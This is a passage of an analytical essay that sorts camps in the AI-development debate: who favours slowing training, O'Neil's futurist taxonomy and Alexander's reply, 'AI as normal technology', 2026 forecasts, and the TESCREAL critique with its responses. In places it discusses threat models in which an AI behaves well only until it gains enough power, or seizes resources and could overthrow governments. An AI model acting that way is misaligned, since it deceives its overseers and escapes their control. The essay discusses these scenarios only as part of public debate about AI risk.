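The table gives each camp's answer to the question. The two wings of transhumanism have given no joint answer, so the answers in their rows are inferred from the principles that Hughes describes.

| Camp | Should training be slowed? | Premise | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian transhumanists | No | Regulation delays longer and better lives | Individuals and markets |
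| Technoprogressives | Where safety or fairness requires it | Technology benefits everyone only through collective action | Democratic governments |
| Goertzel, cosmist | No | The argument that superhuman AI will kill everyone is wrong | Many developers, without central control |
| Andreessen | No | AI will save lives, so delay kills | Markets |
| Founders of e/acc | No | Competition adapts better than any controller | Markets |
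| Buterin, d/acc | Not as a rule, but prepare a way to pause | Defences must be ready before the dangers | Many parties, with international checks |
| Progress studies | Divided; Cowen is against | Dispute over whether society can learn from AI's failures | No common answer |
| Amodei | Yes, but not stopped | AI can be made safe, and authoritarian states must not get there first | Leading laboratories, mainly within America |
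| Lifland | Yes, with a pause at once | Safety will take many years | America and China, by agreement |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Stop until alignment is solved | Superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone | Governments, worldwide |

Rationalists and effective altruists have no rows of their own, since their members can hold any of the last three positions, among others.

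Classifying these thinkers only by whether they favor fast or slow development would group Amodei with Lifland and place Buterin nearer to Andreessen. They divide differently over who should decide. Lifland and the technoprogressives rely on governments, while Amodei trusts the leading laboratories, which puts him at odds with Buterin.

The answers also differ in what could change them. Good evidence that alignment was easy would remove Lifland's reason for a long pause and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reason for a halt. Amodei says he would stop if there were good evidence that alignment was hopeless. The same evidence ought to change the minds of accelerationists who think rogue AI is vanishingly unlikely. It might not change the minds of those who would accept machines as humanity's successors, because their support for acceleration never depended on human survival.

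## Sorting by belief in a singularity and by hope or fear

Amodei, Lifland and the accelerationists argue about what people should do with AI. Outside critics often ask what each of them expects to happen and whether they are pleased about it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists this way in *Know Thy Futurist*, her October 2017 essay in Boston Review. O'Neil had worked at a hedge fund and written *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about how automated scoring harms poor people. She counts herself as a futurist, which she defines as anyone who spends serious time forming theories about society's future.

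### O'Neil's two axes

One of O'Neil's axes measures how firmly a futurist believes in a singularity. She loosely describes the singularity as a moment when technology improves so fast that existence itself changes, perhaps because a computer becomes self-aware or humans merge with machines. The other axis measures worry, and separates utopians, who look for the good that technology can do, from dystopians, who look for the harm. O'Neil thinks the two hardly ever consider the same technologies. Combining the axes gives four groups.

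The hopeful believers include Kurzweil, Seasteaders who want floating cities beyond the reach of any government, and people trying to raise their own intelligence or live forever. O'Neil describes them as mostly white men, young or middle-aged, whose fortunes from Silicon Valley or hedge funds put them in the richest 0.1%. In her account, nobody has ever oppressed them, so death and disease are the only threats they have left. She says they have an "I win" blind spot, meaning they believe that a system must be good if it works for them.

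O'Neil's hopeful sceptics do not talk about a singularity but make a living by praising technology, either in paid speeches on the latest idea, such as Bitcoin, or as futurists for large companies. They are not very rich but would like to be. More of them are women than in either group of believers, but O'Neil does not count this as progress because she sees them as the movement's sales force.

O'Neil places herself among the worried sceptics, who have "no money and not much influence" and are mostly women, gay men and people of colour. They worry about software already in use, such as personality tests that screen out qualified job applicants and risk scores that lead judges to give longer sentences.

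AI safety falls among the worried believers, with LessWrong and the effective altruists. They are mostly men, though the hopeful believers are even more heavily male, and they read dystopian science fiction when young. O'Neil calls them "fundamentally sympathetic figures" because she thinks they started well, Yudkowsky by teaching people to reason and effective altruists by giving generously. In her account, calculation then led both groups to lose touch with the world. LessWrong became absorbed in probability theory and in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures anyone who imagined it but did not help create it. Some effective altruists turned from present suffering to existential risk.

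O'Neil's best evidence is a calculation from Bostrom's institute, which values cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. That is right only if the future holds about 10⁴⁰ expected lives. O'Neil has reason to distrust the result, since a large enough guess about the number of future lives can outweigh any present need. But people who think a catastrophe is likely enough can fear AI for the sake of those alive today, without counting anyone unborn. O'Neil calls the chance of catastrophe small but gives no argument for that claim.

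O'Neil concludes that her taxonomy hardly matters to the average person. Companies already use algorithms to charge people with low credit scores more for insurance, and Starbucks uses one to schedule its staff. Someone who loses out from such a decision sees old-fashioned power and does not care how intelligent the machine is. O'Neil sees a struggle over whose story of the future wins, that of oligarchs who want to live forever or that of gig workers who want affordable health care. Her worst case is a capitalism with ever stronger tools and no sceptics among the elite. Other critics have since used power as their only criterion.

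### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, published on Slate Star Codex five days later, made five objections. The main one is that O'Neil describes who holds each view but never asks whether the view is true. Alexander is right. The sex, race and income of Kurzweil's admirers have no bearing on whether machines will surpass human intelligence. His objection also undermines O'Neil's complaint that most futurists are talking about "sci-fi fantasies", because she gives no reason to think the fantasies will not come true. But he goes too far when he says that she infers a bad future from the makeup of her own group. Her evidence is the job tests and the sentencing scores, which do harm no matter who complains about them.

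Alexander also says that O'Neil does not understand what a singularity is. Her examples of what the hopeful believers want include medical breakthroughs and the blood of young people, but neither requires runaway technological progress, and nor does seasteading. The criticism is weaker in the case of Kurzweil, who does expect humans to merge with their machines. Alexander's own definition, a point where progress becomes almost infinitely fast and nobody can predict what follows, would also exclude some of the people who use the word. Still, because O'Neil sorts people by this belief, she has to check whether they hold it, and she spends more time discussing their wealth.

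Alexander's weakest objection is about which technologies O'Neil links to privilege. Alexander accuses her of treating "better quality of life through medical breakthroughs" as something only privileged white men could want. In O'Neil's essay, that phrase describes what the hopeful believers talk about in public, but she says they privately want technical fixes for physical problems. Alexander adds that all her examples of worrying technology are forms of algorithmic bias. Most are, but she also mentions Facebook's power to manipulate democracy.

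Alexander's objection about conflict between the groups matters more for AI safety. He imagines an article that divides climate scientists into those who indulge in science fiction about flooded cities and those who do important work on hurricanes and spreading deserts. This division would be absurd, because most people who worry about the climate worry about both. His real example is the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, held in January 2017. Its organisers were mainly interested in superintelligence, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave the subject a lot of time. The participants signed principles that called for work on both problems. Alexander also notes that Jed McCaleb, who founded the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

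The conference is good evidence that people can take both concerns seriously, but it does not support Alexander's conclusion that futurists from all four groups are "either allies, or the same people". O'Neil herself was not an ally. The comparison with climate science is too reassuring. Cutting emissions helps with both hurricanes and flooded cities because they have a common cause, but a remedy for one danger of AI may make another worse.

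Alexander's last objection is to the claim about the average person. He replies that a singularity will kill average people if it goes badly and end poverty and disease if it goes well. He asks O'Neil only to admit that either outcome would make a difference, not to believe that either will happen. He is right. O'Neil's point holds for a future in which a few people use superintelligent machines to rule the rest, since that would resemble a harsher version of the present, but it does not hold for extinction, which is what the worried believers fear.

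### Forecasts or coalitions?

Alexander faulted O'Neil for not making a forecast. A LessWrong writer who read both essays thought hers was much better than he had suggested, and read it as an analysis of coalitions. O'Neil had said that she took futurists seriously because of their money and influence, and that she wanted to understand their motives, "however unscientifically". In the LessWrong writer's view, most people have learned from experience that abstract arguments are usually a way of gathering allies, so they look at who is speaking before deciding whether to listen. The writer found this sad but reasonable, and gave OpenAI as an example. OpenAI had presented itself as an answer to the risks of AI, but nearly every argument about those risks implied that its announced mission was a mistake, so anyone who used those arguments to predict what it would do would have been wrong.

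This is a fair account of what O'Neil was doing, but it defends a harmful habit, because people who ignore arguments from outside their own coalition will ignore the good ones too and may never discover that they were wrong. An analysis of coalitions also has to show what people gain from their views. O'Neil does this well for the paid speakers, whose customers want good news, but not for LessWrong or most effective altruists, whom she presents as well-meaning people with bad priorities. That is a judgement about their ideas, so it needs the kind of argument that Alexander asked for.

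### People who fit more than one group

Elon Musk is the one worried believer to whom O'Neil does attribute a motive. She says she will "shove" him into this group although he is not a perfect fit. His wealth and power suggest the hopeful believers, but he goes to effective altruism events and warns that computers could start a world war. She writes that a cynic might suspect he hopes to sell his services as a mediator between humans and a superintelligent AI. Alexander thought this passage revealed her real criterion. If Musk "probably belongs" with the optimists because he is rich, even though he fears that the singularity will destroy the world, then O'Neil is sorting by wealth.

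Amodei poses a different problem for O'Neil's axis, which puts hope and fear at opposite ends. He builds advanced AI while calling for a slowdown, and he has plenty of both hope and fear. These are consistent, just as a surgeon may expect an operation to save a patient and still be afraid of it.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is even harder to classify. His forecast puts him among the worried believers, but he recently joined the board of OpenAI, which is building the technology he fears. While he worked there, he invented a standard method of training AI models on human judgements. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports his estimate that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said he wants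 the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Critics now commonly apply O'Neil's cynical explanation of Musk to the whole industry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that Amodei, Altman and Musk may support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Their position is sounder, because a selfish motive is a reason to check a warning but not evidence that it is false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has no AI to sell, gives a more alarming warning than any of the three men.

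### Worry without a singularity

O'Neil never argued that a singularity was not coming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. The word does not mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

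They distinguish several steps that people often merge when they talk of an explosion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before they gained much. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road kill people.

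Narayanan and Kapoor also think that writers on superintelligence are wrong to compare AI with unaided humans. Narayanan and Kapoor care about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have always increased by using tools. An AI that outperforms an unaided person may still not outperform people who use AI. They make the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

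Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with the wrong goals causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The usual example is an AI told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They answer that nobody would give so much power to a system that had not first behaved sensibly in less important jobs. This argument works against a machine that takes its goal too literally, but less well against one that behaves itself only until it has enough power, which is the case many AI safety researchers fear. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Much of their disagreement with AI safety is about whether detection will keep up.

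If they are right, AI's most important dangers are bias, job losses, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, which is close to O'Neil's list. They also show why Alexander's comparison with climate science fails. Buterin's objection to Plan C applies here too, since keeping advanced models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore belong in O'Neil's own group, though their argument doesn't mention anyone's sex or income. But they are less worried than she is. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and described a future in which AI greatly amplifies what people can do.

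The computer scientist Cal Newport is a clearer example of a worried sceptic. On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea of AI that programs better AI as a trope from the 1960s, linking to Good's paper. But the age of Good's argument does not count against it, and AI is now improving rapidly at both programming and AI research, as Narayanan told his audience.

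### Sorting by rhetoric, or by forecast alone

The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, instead sorts futurist writing by what the author uses the future for. Pundits use it to liven up commentary on the present. Professional techno-optimists sell cheerful scenarios to business leaders, and Karpf thinks they insist on staying positive as a way of telling regulators and citizens not to interfere. Science fiction writers use the future as a setting. The writers he calls Cassandras use it as a warning and hope to be wrong.

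Karpf distinguishes "Doomers," who say that the end is near, from Cassandras, who say that it is near "unless" people act. His examples of successful warnings are those about the hole in the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug, where people listened and prevented the worst. By this criterion, most of AI safety is Cassandra futurism. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute qualifies, since it would have no reason to campaign for a halt if it thought nothing could help. O'Neil's essay is also a Cassandra's warning, so Karpf's scheme would put her in the same category as Yudkowsky. Because Karpf classifies pieces of writing, he can count Amodei as an optimist one month and a Cassandra the next.

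A reader made a similar point about agency in a comment under mathbabe's *Essays* (2017), the post that announced O'Neil's essay. The reader proposed three axes taken from the scholar Richard Landes, one of which was whether people play an active or a passive part in the change they expect. O'Neil's grid leaves out this distinction, which separates someone who campaigns against a danger from someone who merely waits for it.

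Readers cannot use Karpf's scheme to decide whether to believe a warning. He admits that a Cassandra can sound exactly like someone spreading a moral panic, and he advises readers to examine the evidence, which for AI safety means the forecasts.

Some critics classify futurists by their forecast alone. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a blog post, argues that techno-optimists are optimistic about the speed and size of technological change, but not necessarily about its effects. Both sides expect godlike machines and disagree about whether they will bring a golden age or exterminate humanity, so the post calls their quarrel "a sectarian disagreement". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise find that utopians and dystopians both treat AI as something like a separate species.

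Yudkowsky's history supports this view, since he went from hope to fear without giving up his belief in a coming superintelligence. But a critic who used only this criterion would put Andreessen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the same camp, although he wants faster development and the institute advocates a halt. The blog also traces their shared belief to a science fiction trope in which any sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and acquires a desire for revenge and a survival instinct. AI safety's arguments do not depend on any of this. The hypothetical paperclip-maker has no desire for revenge, and takes power because power helps it make paperclips. Superintelligence also would not have to appear by accident, since companies are trying to build it.

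### How AI progress has changed the axis

When O'Neil wrote, optimists cited chess and Go to show what AI could do, and she could treat belief in a singularity as eccentric. In late 2026, people who build and study AI disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive within a few years or take considerably longer.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so someone may accept the direction but doubt the pace, a position that can't be placed on O'Neil's single axis.

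Recent forecasts show how wide the range is:

| Forecaster | Forecast in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | One in three chance, within a year, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Pause work on algorithms until laboratories are secure |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | More than 50% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Slow the AI companies substantially |
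| Patel, November | Superintelligence by 2030 | Make a plan, and stop antagonising China if a treaty is needed |
| Ege Erdil, November | About 20% for the explosion that Kokotajlo expects; full automation most likely around 2040 | Too early to pause, but a plan is needed |
| Narayanan, July | Gradual change, unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern | Adapt, and build skills that complement AI |
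| Newport, September | Superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all | Treat the attempt to build it as a source of harm |

Patel gives his forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo and Erdil gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion Patel hosted on 27 November. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project with Lifland, and Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that it can. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably then accelerate a great deal.

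Erdil was the more sceptical of the two, yet he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in little more than two years at about one in five. O'Neil had gently mocked people for trying to estimate a "small (but positive!)" probability that machines would become self-aware and things would go wrong. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil had earlier argued that AI would take thirty to thirty-five years or more to drive substantial economic growth. He now expects full automation, a different and if anything more demanding milestone, in about fourteen years.

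The sceptical position has also become more conditional. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

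Some evidence supports separating what AI can do from how it affects society. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. A person could therefore expect AI to surpass human experts soon and still expect offices, courts and hospitals to change slowly.

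The forecasts also make it harder to say where AI safety belongs on O'Neil's first axis. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance does not exactly believe in it, but has good reason to prepare for it. O'Neil would have had to put Kokotajlo among the believers and Erdil among the sceptics. Yet Patel, who had expected a debate, found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that civilisation needs a plan "that actually makes sense".

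## Sorting by shared origins: the TESCREAL argument

The best-known attempt to put all these movements into one category sorts them by ancestry and makes little use of their forecasts. In April 2024, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in the journal *First Monday* that seven movements descend from eugenics, and that the beliefs of those movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task. They called the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. AI safety has no letter in the acronym but is included through Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, where many of its researchers started.

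Gebru and Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public discussion between them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists the three kinds of evidence the paper relies on: writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

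### The line from eugenics

The argument begins with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the "human stock" in the decades after Darwin. Early eugenicists hoped that people with desirable traits would have more children, and tried to stop those they judged unfit from having any. Gebru and Torres date a new wave of eugenics to the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Supporters of this new wave say they reject the early eugenicists' prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt that they have abandoned them.

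Transhumanism connects the two periods. Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. The other movements are linked to transhumanism through the people involved. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in their email discussions. Yudkowsky later founded LessWrong, and Bostrom's work on existential risk became the basis of longtermism, which effective altruists then took up.

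Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements inherited attitudes as well as ideas. They point to a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to the early eugenicists, and to support for Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which suggested that genes may explain part of the gap in IQ scores between races. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes coming across an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student, in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023, but the email did him lasting damage.

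The last shared trait is a belief that the future holds either paradise or apocalypse, which other critics have compared with religion. Gebru and Torres group accelerationists with safety advocates because both hold this belief, and they call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". On this view, an AGI with the right values would solve every human problem, and one with the wrong values would bring "doom". Andreessen emphasises the first outcome and Yudkowsky the second, but both expect AGI to decide humanity's fate.

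### From the family to the race for AGI

Gebru and Torres use funding to link the ideology to the AI industry. Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind after its founders met him through the Singularity Summit in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded Yudkowsky's institute and later invested in Anthropic. Jaiswal's list of the bundle's rich supporters also includes Musk, Altman, Andreessen, Buterin, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire until his exchange collapsed in fraud. Gebru and Torres estimate that such people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

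Gebru and Torres make the causal claim that without the TESCREAL bundle, companies would not be pursuing AGI, or not as hard. They do not accuse every AI engineer of transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, limits the claim to the people who set the goals and pay for the work. Globaia's accompanying notes add that many people in AI do not know how close they are to these beliefs.

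That is most convincing for the early years. In 2010 most academics found AGI an embarrassing subject and it had no customers, so an investor needed some belief about the future to fund it. Ideology explains less today. In August 2026 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), put Anthropic's annual revenue at a reported rate of $70 billion, and investors can want a share of that without holding any theory of posthumanity. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is also pursuing AGI. Other critics of the industry prefer a commercial explanation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and other companies revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Transhumanists did not invent the ambition either, since the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence.

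Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. An engineer who builds a program to read chest X-rays can specify which images it will receive, which mistakes matter and how many are tolerable, and can then test it. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and conclude that no one can properly test them for safety. They add that these systems use enormous amounts of energy, that their training data are too large for anyone to document, and that companies describe them as humanlike to escape responsibility for what the systems do. They also argue that calling the effort to build them "AI safety" lets a company present itself as protecting humanity while it releases unsafe products. They recommend that researchers build well-defined systems for particular tasks.

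This objection has persisted despite at least one attempt to answer it. In late 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors proposed to define AGI as AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, and to score it on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence tests. On their podcast that December, Hanna and Bender, two allies of Gebru, accused the group of concealing the gap. They had a point, because a list of abilities describes what a machine can do, but a safety test also has to specify where people will use it and what may go wrong there. Basing the scores on intelligence-test research is also unlikely to reassure critics who worry about a preoccupation with IQ.

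Still, it does not follow that people should build only narrow systems. Evaluators can test a general model for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a virus, even if they can never test it for everything. How reassuring those tests are depends on how bad the untested failures might be. Although neither side would welcome the comparison, Gebru and Torres are close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on that question.

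### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

The TESCREAL family of movements, once known for boundless optimism, became known for fearing its own favourite technology. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, proposed an explanation for this change a year before the *First Monday* paper. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders and funders used it to bring transhumanist aims into respectable philanthropy.

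According to Gleiberman, the Extropians' hostility to government had become a liability by the late 1990s. In a 2002 strategy paper, the left-wing transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". He expected the movement to win more support if it accepted government action to make new technologies safe and available to all. Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism", the presentation of transhumanist goals as humanitarian work.

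Some appeals promised to save lives directly. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that nothing would do more good per dollar than a singularity. Aubrey de Grey argued in 2006 that research on ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry, because over 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young. Andreessen later relied on the same sort of count when he accused those who delay AI of murder. But these appeals still sounded like techno-optimism. Gleiberman thinks warnings about existential risk worked better, because they let transhumanists talk about caution while recommending the same technologies.

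An argument in Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" made this possible. Bostrom estimated that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a civilisation in space would last a billion years at a constant size. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years of that civilisation. Someone who counts future lives as Bostrom does should therefore accept a delay of millions of years to gain that one point.

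Gleiberman argues that effective altruists then led donors to this conclusion by starting with global poverty. People first learned to help strangers in distant countries, and later heard that most strangers will live in the distant future. In Gleiberman's account, "longtermism" was a new name for the old programme. Gleiberman calls the technique inoculation, meaning that an advocate admits a project's dangers in advance, which protects the project from attack and makes its supporters the natural people to manage those dangers.

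Gleiberman's best evidence comes from statements by safety advocates who fear advanced AI but don't want to give it up. Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy" if machine intelligence never arrived. Soares, now the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy on a scale comparable to AGI wiping humanity out.

A Trojan horse, however, implies deliberate concealment, and the evidence for that is thinner. Hughes's strategy paper shows that he saw a political advantage in safety, but he and his allies also believed in regulation and fought the libertarians over it for years. Yudkowsky, by his own account, came to fear AI years before his institute's official mission mentioned humanity's survival, whereas people who adopt a fear for appearances usually publicize it from the start. Gleiberman also writes that effective altruists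 think a halt to superintelligence would be wrong-headed, but Yudkowsky had publicly demanded one in March 2023, a month before the paper's date.

Gleiberman's claims about effects are better supported than those about intentions. People worried about AI helped found OpenAI and then Anthropic, and both companies sped up the AI race. That could happen without deception if sincere people each thought the technology would be safer in their own hands.

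### Replies from two kinds of futurist

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist and Rationalist communities, accepts part of the TESCREAL argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very odd, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech. A medieval peasant would notice those shared beliefs at once, and might need a term such as "liberal democracy" to make sense of the parties' quarrels. Brennan suggests that "TESCREAL" could likewise help outsiders understand disputes in Silicon Valley.

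Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as a creed that everyone in it must hold. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also objects that Torres presents philosophers' thought experiments as if they were plans. One such experiment asks whether to torture one person to spare an astronomical number of others a speck of dust in the eye, and moral philosophers of all schools discuss repugnant cases. Brennan admits that effective altruists act on philosophy more than most people do, and that this is a danger. Many of them speak of getting off "the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument further once its conclusion becomes monstrous. But Brennan concedes that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that people squirm and want to change the subject when asked how they chose theirs.

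Brennan then responds to the charge that longtermists sacrifice living people to imaginary ones. People who worry about AI mostly expect the danger within this century, so their concern does not depend on multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of unborn people. Caring about future people can also favour causes that Torres supports. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. That would give someone who counts only the living a reason to do somewhat more about the climate, but it would give a longtermist a reason to consider grounding the world's aircraft. The only reason longtermists do not campaign for this is that they think other dangers are greater. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts.

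Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan responds by asking what would happen to premature babies in intensive care, or to Brennan's own child, who has access to all human knowledge and uses it mainly to learn about Minecraft. Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's proposal for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI. But Torres supports a moratorium too, and Brennan does not see how anyone could enforce one without some threat of force.

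Brennan's criticism of Torres for treating the bundle as one creed holds up, but the rest of the essay is weaker. Brennan writes that the dispute is about facts, then contradicts this near the end by saying it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The essay also responds more to Torres's magazine articles than to the *First Monday* paper, and it does not address the bundle's descent from eugenics.

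Hughes, writing from the left, has also replied, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh. They discussed it on a left-wing podcast, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They object to the acronym and think it is a mistake to worry about a transhumanist future when people have present technologies to contend with. They also distinguish "bourgeois futurism" from their own alternative. If the left treated every large hope for technology as a billionaire's ideology, it would let billionaires decide the future.

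They have some historical support. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote about babies grown outside the womb, mechanical bodies and life in space, and both became prominent Marxists. Hughes also found a left-wing majority among the World Transhumanist Association's members. Defining the bundle by its rich supporters leaves such people out. But left-wing origins don't rebut the charge of eugenics, because eugenics attracted many socialists in Haldane and Bernal's time.

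Gebru and Torres base their argument on published manifestos and known donations, and it doesn't require anyone to have met in secret, so it is wrong to call it a conspiracy theory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of the labels in the acronym. The accusation would be fairer against Gleiberman, whose "Trojan horse" argument alleges a hidden aim.

### What an origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton introduced the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity. AI ethics researchers now use correlation to look for bias in software, and nobody thinks Galton's politics invalidate their results. Similarly, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would obey its makers.

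*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the coming of God's kingdom. If the origins of people's ideas could refute them, this history would count against Torres as much as the TESCREAL history counts against Bostrom.

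A movement's origins can still suggest which of its assumptions to check. If its members took their idea of intelligence from people who ranked human beings on a single scale, they may have kept the scale without noticing, and much AI forecasting does treat intelligence as one quantity that brings power in proportion. Narayanan and Kapoor examined this assumption when they separated intelligence from power, and their argument did not depend on tracing the idea to Galton.

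The eugenics charge also depends on what made eugenics wrong. American states sterilised tens of thousands of people against their will. If the central wrong was coercion, transhumanists who want parents to choose their children's genes are doing something different, even if unwise. If it was the belief that some kinds of people are better than others, the resemblance is closer, and Bostrom's email is relevant. His *Superintelligence* (2014), one of AI safety's founding books, discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. But research on keeping a machine under control does not involve deciding who may have children or whose life is worth more. The history of eugenics is therefore less relevant to a person's work the more that work concerns machines instead of human breeding.

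A movement's origins matter more when its members ask for trust. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his letter introduced many people to the fear of AI. A week later, Duncan (2026) responded in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* with a history of the Rationalists that includes abusive psychological experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argued that this history matters now because the community's alumni want the public to trust them on AI. This argument is reasonable because members of the public cannot check most claims about AI for themselves, so they have to judge the people who make them. The Rationalists' record of bad judgement is a reason to ask for independent evidence, but not to believe the opposite of whatever they say, and it has very little bearing on a researcher who never belonged to the community.

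### Amodei's reading

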